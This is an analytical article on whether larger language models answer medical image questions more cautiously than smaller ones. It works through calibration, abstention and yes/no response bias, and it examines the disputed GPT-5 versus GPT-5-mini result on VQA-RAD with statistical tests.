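# Do larger language models answer more cautiously than smaller ones? Calibration, abstention and size reversals on small specialised tests such as VQA-RAD

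## The claim about cautious larger models, and the terms needed to test it

Larger language models usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, published in August 2025 by Wang, Hu and colleagues at Emory University, compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, on a range of medical tests. GPT-5 matched or beat both on every test except VQA-RAD, a small radiology set, where it got 70.92% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini got 74.90%. The researchers suggested as a possible explanation that larger models "might adopt a more cautious approach in selecting answers" on smaller datasets, and so get fewer right.

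VQA-RAD is a set of questions that clinicians asked about radiology images, with reference answers. Lau, Gayen and colleagues introduced it in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (2018). A model family is a set of models that one developer builds along similar lines at several sizes. Size means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or, if the developer keeps this number private, the developer's own ordering, such as nano, mini and full.

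### Four meanings of "cautious"

Wang, Hu and colleagues did not define a cautious answer, and the word covers at least four behaviours. Suppose that a model receives a chest X-ray with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?", meaning air between the lung and the chest wall. It could be cautious in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | Reply | Where the caution lies |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | "No. Confidence: 55%." | The number is barely above a coin toss. |
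| Hedging | "There may be a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung." | The words "there may be" weaken the answer. |
| Abstention | "I can't tell from this image." | The model gives no answer. |
| Response bias | "No." | The model answers "no" to nearly every such question, whatever the image shows. |

A single "no" reveals nothing about response bias, which shows only across many questions. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, puts a number on it, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the method to language models. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of images with a pneumothorax for which the model answers "yes". Let FA be the false-alarm rate, the share of images without one for which it also answers "yes". With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

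$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr).$$

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of image. The criterion c measures how much evidence it takes to produce a "yes", and a positive c is conservative. A model with 60% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. Another with 78% hits and 22% false alarms has nearly the same d′ and a c of zero: it separates the images equally well but does not lean towards "no". (In a clinic "no" is often the more dangerous error. It is the safer answer only in the sense that it asserts less.)

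The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written after being told the share of AI-written texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. Comparing response bias between a large and a small model therefore requires the same prompt for both.

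Any of the four behaviours can occur without the others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) that low confidence without abstention is common. They tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The prompt explained that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and an abstention scored zero. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is 91% for a penalty of ten. At penalties of ten and more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% and GPT-5-mini 67%, so both should have abstained on most questions, but they and the other models in the study almost never abstained.

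*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats abstention as a second decision, about whether to commit to an answer the model has already formed. Confidence may influence that decision without fully determining it.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an experiment that separates response bias from abstention. It tested vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, with the same photograph of a cat in place of every chest X-ray. Several models answered "no" whenever they answered a question about the presence of a finding. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, often declined to answer. It gave no answer 1,599 of the times it was shown the cat, and in 1,562 of those cases it wrote "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". A test that counts correct answers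 gives a point for saying "no" to the cat whenever "no" is the reference answer, but gives none for declining.

Hedging needs separate treatment because it is a property of wording. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish the uncertainty that a model's words convey from its intrinsic uncertainty, defined as how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term decisiveness for how certain an assertion sounds to a reader. The uncertainty in a model's wording often doesn't match its intrinsic uncertainty. For example, a model could write "possibly" before an answer that it would repeat every time if asked twenty times. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most models produce poorly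 calibrated hedges unless the prompt or further training corrects them, and human readers differ considerably in how much doubt they hear in the same phrase.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Low confidence is therefore not a fault in itself. A model that reports 55% confidence on hard questions and gets 55% of them right is well calibrated on those questions.

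The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. The more common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the N answers into K groups of similar confidence, usually ten, and takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each group B<sub>k</sub>, weighted by the size of the group:

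$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

A model can have a nonzero ECE and an overconfidence gap of zero, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. For example, a model might answer ten yes/no questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 50%. If it gets four of the first five right (80%) and three of the second five (60%), confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each group. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The mean confidence is 70% and seven of the ten answers are correct, so the overconfidence gap is zero.

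ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but not its direction. An underconfident model can have as high an ECE as an overconfident one, so a study that reports only ECE cannot show that a larger model is more cautious. ECE also becomes unreliable when almost all answers have confidence near 100%, because most of the confidence groups are then nearly empty. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with radiology questions and added a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group.

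Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. Seven of the ten answers above are correct and three are wrong, which gives 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in eight pairs, lower in three and equal in ten, so the AUROC is (8 + 10/2)/21, or about 0.62.

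A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its average confidence in a group of answers matches the share that are right, without discriminating well, which requires giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

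Byun and colleagues showed the same separation on real data. They applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that maps each confidence score to a more realistic one while keeping the scores in the same order. For mid-sized models' stated confidence on closed (yes/no) questions, the average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.038. The AUROC did not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Discrimination also affects how many correct answers a model loses by being cautious, so two equally cautious models can lose very different shares. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%.

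### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of these measures need a confidence score for each answer, and researchers obtain one in three main ways.

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next one. If it assigns 0.72 to "no" and 0.18 to "yes", its confidence in "no" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. This method takes little computation, but the result depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and measured their token probabilities in different contexts. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The method also requires access that developers may refuse. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message for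 the GPT-5 series stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". One forum post is thin evidence, but it suggests that outsiders cannot measure GPT-5 this way.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no such access. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence, so 17 "no" answers out of 20 give 85%. Byun and colleagues used 20 samples per question, and the radiology study *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* used 15. Open questions, which take free-text answers, need an extra step to group replies with the same meaning, such as "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region". The method measures consistency, and a model can consistently repeat an error. On the closed questions of SLAKE,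 another radiology set, Qwen3-VL-32B had a mean confidence of 100% by this measure, an accuracy of 80.3% and an AUROC of 0.500, the value for guessing.

The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number may not reflect the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its own answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this later choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. A low stated number may thus be closer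 to a reluctance to commit than to an estimate of error, which would make it a reasonable measure of caution but a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

Hedged wording can be a further measure of caution if a second model rates how certain each answer sounds. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores hedged wording separately from stated confidence numbers and token probabilities.

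No single method of estimating confidence is best on every dataset. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 variants on medical data. Some that rely on the model's stated confidence did better on two sets of doctor–patient dialogues and much worse on cases from licensing exams. The choice of method can also change how well calibrated a single model appears. On the closed radiology questions of Byun and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.122 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples and 0.376 when the model stated its confidence. Confidence scores for a large and a small model are comparable only if they come from the same method and the same prompt.

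### What the claim predicts

If caution explains the VQA-RAD result, GPT-5 must be more cautious than GPT-5-mini on the same questions. It would have to report lower confidence relative to its accuracy, hedge or abstain more often, or lean further towards the safer answer. This caution must also lower its score. A model loses no points if it states 55% confidence but still picks the right option, or if it abstains only where it would have been wrong. GPT-5's extra errors should therefore be on questions that it would have answered correctly with less caution. If it gave those wrong answers with high confidence, the explanation fails, even if the model is cautious elsewhere.

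## The GPT-5 result on VQA-RAD and what it can show

VQA-RAD holds 2,244 questions about 314 images. Wang and colleagues ran their comparison on only the 251 closed questions in its test portion. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the researchers gave the models no worked examples and did not train them on the dataset. They asked each question in a separate chat. The first message contained the question, the image and the words "Let's think step by step", and the model replied with its reasoning. In a second message, the researchers asked for the letter of one option, and they scored only that letter.

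On VQA-RAD, GPT-5 scored four points below GPT-5-mini and only one point above the older GPT-4o, which scored 69.91%. GPT-5-nano came last with 65.34%. The same researchers found GPT-5 well ahead of GPT-5-mini on MedXpertQA, a harder set of expert-level medical questions. On the part with images, GPT-5 got 69.99% of the reasoning questions right and GPT-5-mini got 60.51%. On the understanding questions, the scores were 74.37% and 61.37%. GPT-5 also led by 11 points on the text-only part.

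### The two explanations

Wang and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the reversal on VQA-RAD. One is "dataset-specific overfitting" in GPT-5-mini, which would mean the smaller model had picked up quirks of this dataset during OpenAI's training and scored above its true ability. The other is caution in GPT-5, which they also called conservative reasoning.

They measured neither. They reported one accuracy figure per model, with no confidence scores, no count of "yes" and "no" answers and no analysis of the questions on which the two models differed. They also did not test for overfitting, which they could have done by checking whether GPT-5-mini did equally well on reworded questions.

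The small size of the dataset also cannot have made GPT-5 more cautious, because each chat contained a single question and nothing in the prompt indicated that the dataset held only 251. Any caution would need another trigger, such as the subject matter or the look of the images. Because the last message asked for a letter, caution could lower GPT-5's score mainly by changing which letter it picked, for instance by biasing it towards "no".

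### The same figures with the names exchanged

Days later, the same Emory group released another paper on GPT-5, covering radiology, radiation oncology and medical physics. It also includes a VQA-RAD test of the same four models:

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Medical-physics paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.92% | 74.90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.90% | 70.92% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65.34% | 65.34% |
| GPT-4o | 69.91% | 69.91% |

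The medical-physics paper gives the same percentages, but with the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini swapped. There is therefore no reversal to explain in that paper, and the group presented the 74.90% as a clear win for GPT-5.

Most likely, both papers used a single set of results and one of them attached two of the scores to the wrong models. The papers describe different prompts, since the medical-physics paper has no step-by-step reasoning, but two experiments with different prompts would hardly produce the same four percentages to the second decimal. A coincidence is even less likely because both papers give GPT-4o a score of 69.91%, which does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 251. With 175 correct the score would be 69.72%, and with 176 it would be 70.12%. The score would fit 158 correct out of 226, so perhaps it covers fewer questions, or perhaps someone mistyped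 it.

It is harder to tell which paper has the error. Two points favour the original labelling. Wang and colleagues called the larger model's loss unexpected and discussed it twice, which gave them a natural occasion to check the labels. The medical-physics paper also contains at least one separate error, since it gives GPT-4o's score on a set of 150 physics questions as 78.0% in the abstract and 83.3% in the results. However, GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-5-mini on every other test that Wang and colleagues ran, so the exchanged labels fit the general pattern better. In their tables, the gain over GPT-4o appears beside GPT-5's score in every row except the one for VQA-RAD, where it appears beside GPT-5-mini's 74.90%. That score may originally have been labelled as GPT-5's, or the researchers may simply have marked the best result.

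The group has not published a correction that settles the matter. Wang and colleagues posted their paper on 11 August 2025 and replaced it two days later with a version whose only comment is "Corrected some typos". That version was still current in January 2026. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) brought together the group's GPT-5 results. It kept the original labels and did not cite the medical-physics paper or mention the conflict. All four scores are again the same, including the odd 69.91%, so it almost certainly reprints the earlier results rather than reporting a new run. Still, the group had another chance to change the labels and did not, which is weak evidence that the original ones are right.

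Wang and colleagues and Florea and colleagues both announced that their code is public, but resolving the conflict would require the saved answers. The procedure stores each model's reasoning and final letter, so anyone with those files could check which model got 188 questions right. They could also count how often each model answered "no" and so check whether GPT-5 leaned towards the safer answer at all.

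The August paper had suggested overfitting in the smaller model, but in the review Florea and colleagues wrote instead of "benchmark-specific variability in a small test set", in other words chance. They kept the passage about cautious larger models almost word for word. They also stated that accuracy was their only metric and listed calibration and error analysis as future work, so seven months after the caution hypothesis first appeared, its proponents had not tested it.

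### How much ten questions can show

Even if the original labels are correct, the reversal is a difference of only ten questions out of 251. A score of 70.92% is 178 correct answers, and 74.90% is 188.

The simplest way to judge such a gap is to treat the two scores as independent samples. With p₁ and p₂ as the two accuracies and n as the number of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

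$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 4.0 \pm 7.8 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with GPT-5 being about four points better than GPT-5-mini on questions of this kind, with no difference, and with GPT-5-mini being about 12 points better. Swapping the model labels would only reverse the signs, and the interval would still include zero, so the medical-physics paper cannot establish that GPT-5 is better on VQA-RAD either.

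This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both and some are hard for both, and these contain no information about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. Let b be the number that only GPT-5-mini got right and c the number that only GPT-5 got right. Here b − c must equal ten. If the models were equally good, each of these b + c questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

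$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

The researchers did not publish b and c, only the totals from which their difference follows. The result of the test depends heavily on them:

| Only GPT-5-mini right | Only GPT-5 right | Share of the 251 questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4% | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 8% | 0.041 |
| 16 | 6 | 9% | 0.052 |
| 20 | 10 | 12% | 0.10 |
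| 30 | 20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 55 | 45 | 40% | 0.37 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if one model was right and the other wrong on 20 questions or fewer. GPT-5 got 73 questions wrong and GPT-5-mini 63, so at 20 the models would have shared 58 errors, with GPT-5 alone missing 15 questions and GPT-5-mini alone missing 5. If their errors were unrelated, the models would differ on about 100 questions. Models from the same family probably share many errors, so the true number should be below 100, but nobody can tell whether it is 20 or fewer without the individual answers.

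*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, a 2026 paper, tested language models on another small set of radiology questions, about 170 in all, with and without a system for looking up information. Llama 3.3 70B got 135 questions right without the system and 145 with it. This is also a net gain of ten, on fewer questions, and the p-value was 0.144. Without the system, GPT-5 got 142 right and its successor, GPT-5.2, got 134.

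A larger test would be needed to detect a gap of this size reliably. Suppose that the true accuracies are 70.92% and 74.90%, and that a researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. For independent samples, the required number of questions per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}950.$$

This is nearly eight times the number of questions that Wang and colleagues used, and nearly as many as VQA-RAD contains in total, including open questions. With 251 questions, an unpaired comparison would detect the gap only about 17% of the time. A paired test needs fewer questions, about 990 if the two models disagree on a fifth of them and about 490 if they disagree on a tenth. Both numbers still exceed the number of closed test questions in VQA-RAD.

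A non-significant result does not show that the two models are equally good, and the reversal is still somewhat informative if the labels are right. For example, if the models disagree on a fifth of the questions and are equally good, they would finish at least ten questions apart, in either direction, in roughly one test out of five. With the same rate of disagreement, if GPT-5 were really four percentage points better, GPT-5-mini would finish ten or more questions ahead in fewer than one test out of a hundred. The result is therefore evidence against a clear advantage for GPT-5 on these questions, but it does not favour any particular explanation for the lack of one.

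### Other comparisons of the GPT-5 sizes

The medical-physics paper also tested the models on SLAKE, where GPT-5 scored 88.60% and GPT-5-mini 83.51%. SLAKE is also small and specialised, so if larger models generally lost points through caution on such datasets, the effect should have appeared there too. The doubt about the paper's labels weakens this evidence, because if two columns were swapped for VQA-RAD, the same could have happened for SLAKE. GPT-5 was also ahead on the physics questions, with 136 correct answers against 130.

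Florea and colleagues listed further image tests on which GPT-5-mini did better, and extended the caution explanation to them. But their results do not divide neatly into general tests that GPT-5 wins and specialised ones that it loses:

| Test | Images | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMD, abnormality | Mammograms | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| CMMD, malignancy | Mammograms | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| InBreast, malignancy | Mammograms | 35.0% | 40.0% |
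| BraTS, glioblastoma | Brain MRI | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| BreaKHis | Breast tissue under a microscope | 71.7% | 61.2% |
| CBIS-DDSM, abnormality | Mammograms | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| EMBED, breast density | Mammograms | 56.8% | 34.3% |

Reading mammograms is at least as specialised as answering the questions in VQA-RAD. On identifying abnormalities, GPT-5 lost by ten points in CMMD but won by almost 13 in CBIS-DDSM. If caution explains the loss, it is unclear why GPT-5 was not equally cautious on CBIS-DDSM. GPT-5 also scored below GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o on CMMD abnormalities, so one smaller model doing unusually well does not fully explain the loss.

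Independent researchers have compared the GPT-5 sizes on other medical images, though apparently not on VQA-RAD. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) is a set of 1,534 multiple-choice questions with images from the Korean medical licensing examination, many of them about X-rays and CT scans. A full-size GPT-5 model got about 94% right and GPT-5-mini got 90.1%. The gap is again about four points, but this time the larger model did better. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the unpaired margin of error is only about two points with six times as many questions as in the VQA-RAD comparison and accuracies nearer to 100%. The questions test medical knowledge as well as image reading, which may favour a larger model more than VQA-RAD does.

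Later models show small differences between sizes on VQA-RAD, in both directions. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 by the word overlap between their answers and the reference answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.9 and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.5. In MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, the first version with 4 billion parameters scored 49.9, higher than the 46.7 scored by the one with 27 billion. Word overlap is not the same as accuracy, because a correct answer loses points if it is longer or worded differently. The MedGemma scores therefore cannot confirm the GPT-5 result, but they show that a smaller model can score higher on this dataset in another family.

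A much broader comparison also gives reason to expect small gaps. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Sage-Med*, evaluated 77 models on a large collection of medical tests that includes VQA-RAD. Across ten model families, the largest member outscored the smallest by 9.9 points on tests of text understanding but by only 4.3 points on tests of image understanding. Models with extended reasoning did much better on knowledge and reasoning questions but barely better on image perception, averaging 48.1% against 47.6%. Extra parameters and extra reasoning seem to help less when the difficulty lies in seeing the image. A larger model's lead is then narrow enough that a few unlucky questions, or a modest weakness of any kind, can erase it. The comparison did not include GPT-5 or its smaller versions.

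The most direct hint that GPT-5 answers conservatively comes from a different radiology test, *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025), which asked models whether CT and MRI images contained anything abnormal. GPT-5 answered 27.5% of these yes/no questions correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Since 71.9% of the images were abnormal, a model that always answered "no abnormality" would have scored 28.1%, close to GPT-5's result. The researchers suspected that safety training had made GPT-5 reluctant to report abnormalities, but they did not test this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.8%, lower than it would have by always answering "no". It must also have misjudged some normal images or given replies without the expected word, which the automatic scoring counted as wrong.

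GPT-5 leaned less towards "no" when the question named a particular disease. It was right on 54.9% of those questions when the disease was present and on 68.3% when it was absent. These figures are a reason to check GPT-5 for a response bias on VQA-RAD, but they can't tie such a bias to the model's size because Butsanets and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano.

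## How caution could lower a test score

Caution can lower a test score in three ways. On yes/no questions, a model may choose "no" where a less cautious one would choose "yes". It may also decline to answer, which many tests count as an error. On open questions, it may add qualifying words that lower its score under some scoring methods. Each of these produces a different pattern in the model's answers, so anyone who has the saved answers can check for it.

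### A bias towards "no"

Signal detection theory shows how a response bias can cost correct answers even if the model reads the images no worse. The simplest version treats each image as giving the model some amount of evidence that the finding is present. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out for a memory test, and the same formulas work for X-rays. The evidence follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 for images with the finding and on −d′/2 for images without it. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion c. With Φ the standard normal distribution function,

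$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{present}) = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad P(\text{yes}\mid\text{absent}) = \Phi(-d'/2 - c).$$

If "yes" is the correct answer to a share π of the questions, the accuracy is

$$A = \pi\,\Phi(d'/2 - c) + (1-\pi)\,\Phi(d'/2 + c).$$

Suppose that d′ is 1.5 and that half of the questions have "yes" as the correct answer. (For comparison, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which applies the method to animal photographs, equates a d′ of 1 with 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 with 84%, averaged over both kinds of case.) Moving the criterion from neutral to 0.62 has these effects:

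| | Neutral (c = 0) | Cautious (c = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the finding is present | 77.3% | 55.2% |
| Correct when the finding is absent | 77.3% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Share of "no" answers | 50% | 68% |

On 251 questions, the cautious model misses about 28 findings that the neutral one would report and avoids about 18 false alarms. The net loss is ten correct answers, which equals the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so a bias of this size could produce the whole reversal.

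This shift towards "no" would also be easy to see. About 46 answers change from "yes" to "no", which raises the share of "no" answers by 18 percentage points. With 251 questions per model, the margin of error for that difference is about 8 points, so the shift is clearly detectable but the four-point loss of accuracy is not. If GPT-5 was more cautious in this sense, counting its "no" answers would probably show it.

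A bias can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the mix of questions. If "yes" is correct for 70% of them, the same shift lowers accuracy from 77.3% to 66.1%. If "yes" is correct for only 30%, the shift raises accuracy to 80.6%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) similarly points out that a model that judges damaged buildings can gain accuracy by labelling them unsafe more readily if many of them are unsafe, even if it gets no better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

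The correct answers to VQA-RAD's closed questions seem to be split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 118 questions from the test portion whose correct answer is "yes". If these are the only such questions among the 251 closed ones, the correct answer to the other 133, or 53%, is "no". The criterion would then have to move by about 0.7 to lower the score by four points, and the share of "no" answers would rise from 52% to 72%.

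Accuracy alone cannot identify such a bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives an example from a test of whether text-only models know when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (65% and 64%), averaged over cases that did and did not need the tool. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most questions, including many that did not need it. The researchers also showed that moving the criterion can change a score, by training some models to act more readily without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had started out too conservative and fell in those that had started out too permissive.

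The same research gives little reason to expect larger models to be more conservative. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could determine well, 18 were conservative, but model size did not explain the differences. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small fell on opposite sides of neutral. Within several model families, the criterion moved closer to neutral as models grew, though part of this shift came from rising sensitivity, which affects the measure used. The research used text questions about tools, so the result may not hold for medical images.

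A model may also lean towards "no" because it prefers the word. To test for this, the researchers reversed some questions so that "no" meant acting, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. A preference for the word explained most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models, while the other 12 were still conservative after accounting for it. The same check would work on VQA-RAD. If the question is whether the lung is free of a pneumothorax, a model that is reluctant to report one should answer "yes" more often, but a model that merely prefers the word "no" should not.

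Even if a model does lean towards "no", the cause may not be caution. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven small open models on VQA-RAD and two other medical sets. With the correct image, the models answered "yes" to 48.7% of the closed questions. With a randomly chosen medical image, that share fell to 29.4% and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 56.0%, but mean confidence rose from 87% to 90%. So if GPT-5 answered "no" unusually often on VQA-RAD, it might have missed the findings rather than seen them and held back. The estimate of d′ helps to distinguish these explanations, because poorer vision lowers d′ and a pure bias doesn't change it.

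### Yes and no biases in radiology tests

The low GPT-5 scores on RadImageNet-VQA look like the clearest case of such a bias. On the question "Does the {anatomy} look abnormal?", with the name of a body part filled in, Butsanets and colleagues report 25.94% for GPT-5 and 77.07% for InternVL3.5-14B, an open general-purpose model. Most of the images were abnormal, so always answering "yes" would score about 72%, and always answering "no" about 28%. (Each wording was used with a different subset of the images, so the exact figures for this question may differ a little.) GPT-5 scored close to the result for always answering "no", and InternVL close to the result for always answering "yes", so the gap may not mean that InternVL is far better at reading these scans.

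The questions that name a disease are more informative, because "yes" and "no" are each correct for half of them. GPT-5 averaged 61.6% accuracy on these questions and did better on the "no" cases. InternVL had a similar average, 60.2%, but was right on 86.7% of the "yes" cases and only 33.7% of the "no" cases. GPT-5's tendency to answer "no" greatly lowered its score on the abnormality questions.

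Butsanets and colleagues suspected safety training, but two of their other results are hard to explain by a general reluctance to report disease. GPT-5 scored 44.5% on "Is there an abnormality present?" but only 18.2% on "Does this scan reveal any abnormalities?". With more than 200 images for each wording, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and a general reluctance should have affected both scores about equally. The 18.2% is also well below the 28% expected from always answering "no", so GPT-5 must have misjudged some normal images or given replies that the automatic scoring could not parse. In a separate multiple-choice test without images, GPT-5 spread its choices over all the options, whereas MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen".

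The benchmark did not include the smaller versions of GPT-5, but it did include two sizes from each of three open model families. The first two columns below give the published accuracies on the questions that name a disease. The other columns are calculated from these accuracies, assuming that every wrong reply gave the opposite answer and none was a refusal or unreadable.

| Model | Correct, disease present | Correct, disease absent | "No" answers | d′ | c | Average accuracy |
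|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.1% | 21.4% | 22% | −0.02 | −0.78 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% | 47.4% | 39% | 0.44 | −0.28 | 58.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.9% | 27.8% | 21% | 0.49 | −0.83 | 56.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.7% | 33.7% | 24% | 0.69 | −0.77 | 60.2% |
| Lingshu-7B | 57.0% | 78.8% | 61% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 67.9% |
| Lingshu-32B | 46.4% | 88.8% | 71% | 1.13 | 0.65 | 67.6% |

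In every family, the larger model answered "no" more often. For Qwen and InternVL, this brought the criterion closer to neutral, and accuracy rose. In Lingshu, a family of medical models, the 32-billion-parameter model separated the images somewhat better than the 7-billion one but scored no higher. With a neutral criterion it would have reached about 71.3%, so its bias towards "no" lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller model. Wang and colleagues proposed almost exactly this mechanism for GPT-5, and the loss is about the size their explanation requires.

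This evidence still comes from one pair of models on one type of question. On the abnormality questions, where a bias towards "no" considerably lowers accuracy, Lingshu-32B scored 54.5% and Lingshu-7B 47.9%. A stronger general bias towards "no" in the larger model would have lowered its score relative to the smaller model's, though better vision could have outweighed that effect.

Many vision-language models lean towards "yes" instead. Yan and colleagues tested for this by pairing each question about a real finding with one about an invented finding, and gave a model credit only if it answered both correctly. Bias lowers this paired score more than it lowers ordinary accuracy. In the worked example above, the cautious criterion lowers ordinary accuracy by four points, but it lowers the share of pairs answered correctly from 59.8% to 50.5%. A model can even score below the 25% expected from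 random guessing. With a low d′ of 0.5 and a strong lean towards "yes" (c = −1), it would get only about 20% of the pairs right.

Yan and colleagues built a large test called ProbMed from such pairs and found that several well-known models did no better than random guessing on questions about specific findings. Random guessing would score 35.7% on these questions, because some images of normal organs came with only the invented finding. A preference for "yes" explains the lowest score, 0.35%, which came from LLaVA-v1, an early open model that answered "yes" to nearly everything. It explains the stronger models' scores less well. Google's Gemini Pro got 27.9%, and 60% of its errors in a follow-up analysis were invented findings that it accepted. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 35.2%, mainly because it could not tell real findings from invented ones. It denied a real finding in 52% of its errors and accepted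 an invented one in 42%.

Training can reverse a model's bias towards "yes". According to *VaPR* (2025), standard versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2VL and Qwen2.5VL favoured "yes" on a set of everyday images. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models favoured "no", most strongly in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. A difference in bias between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could therefore come from their training rather than their size.

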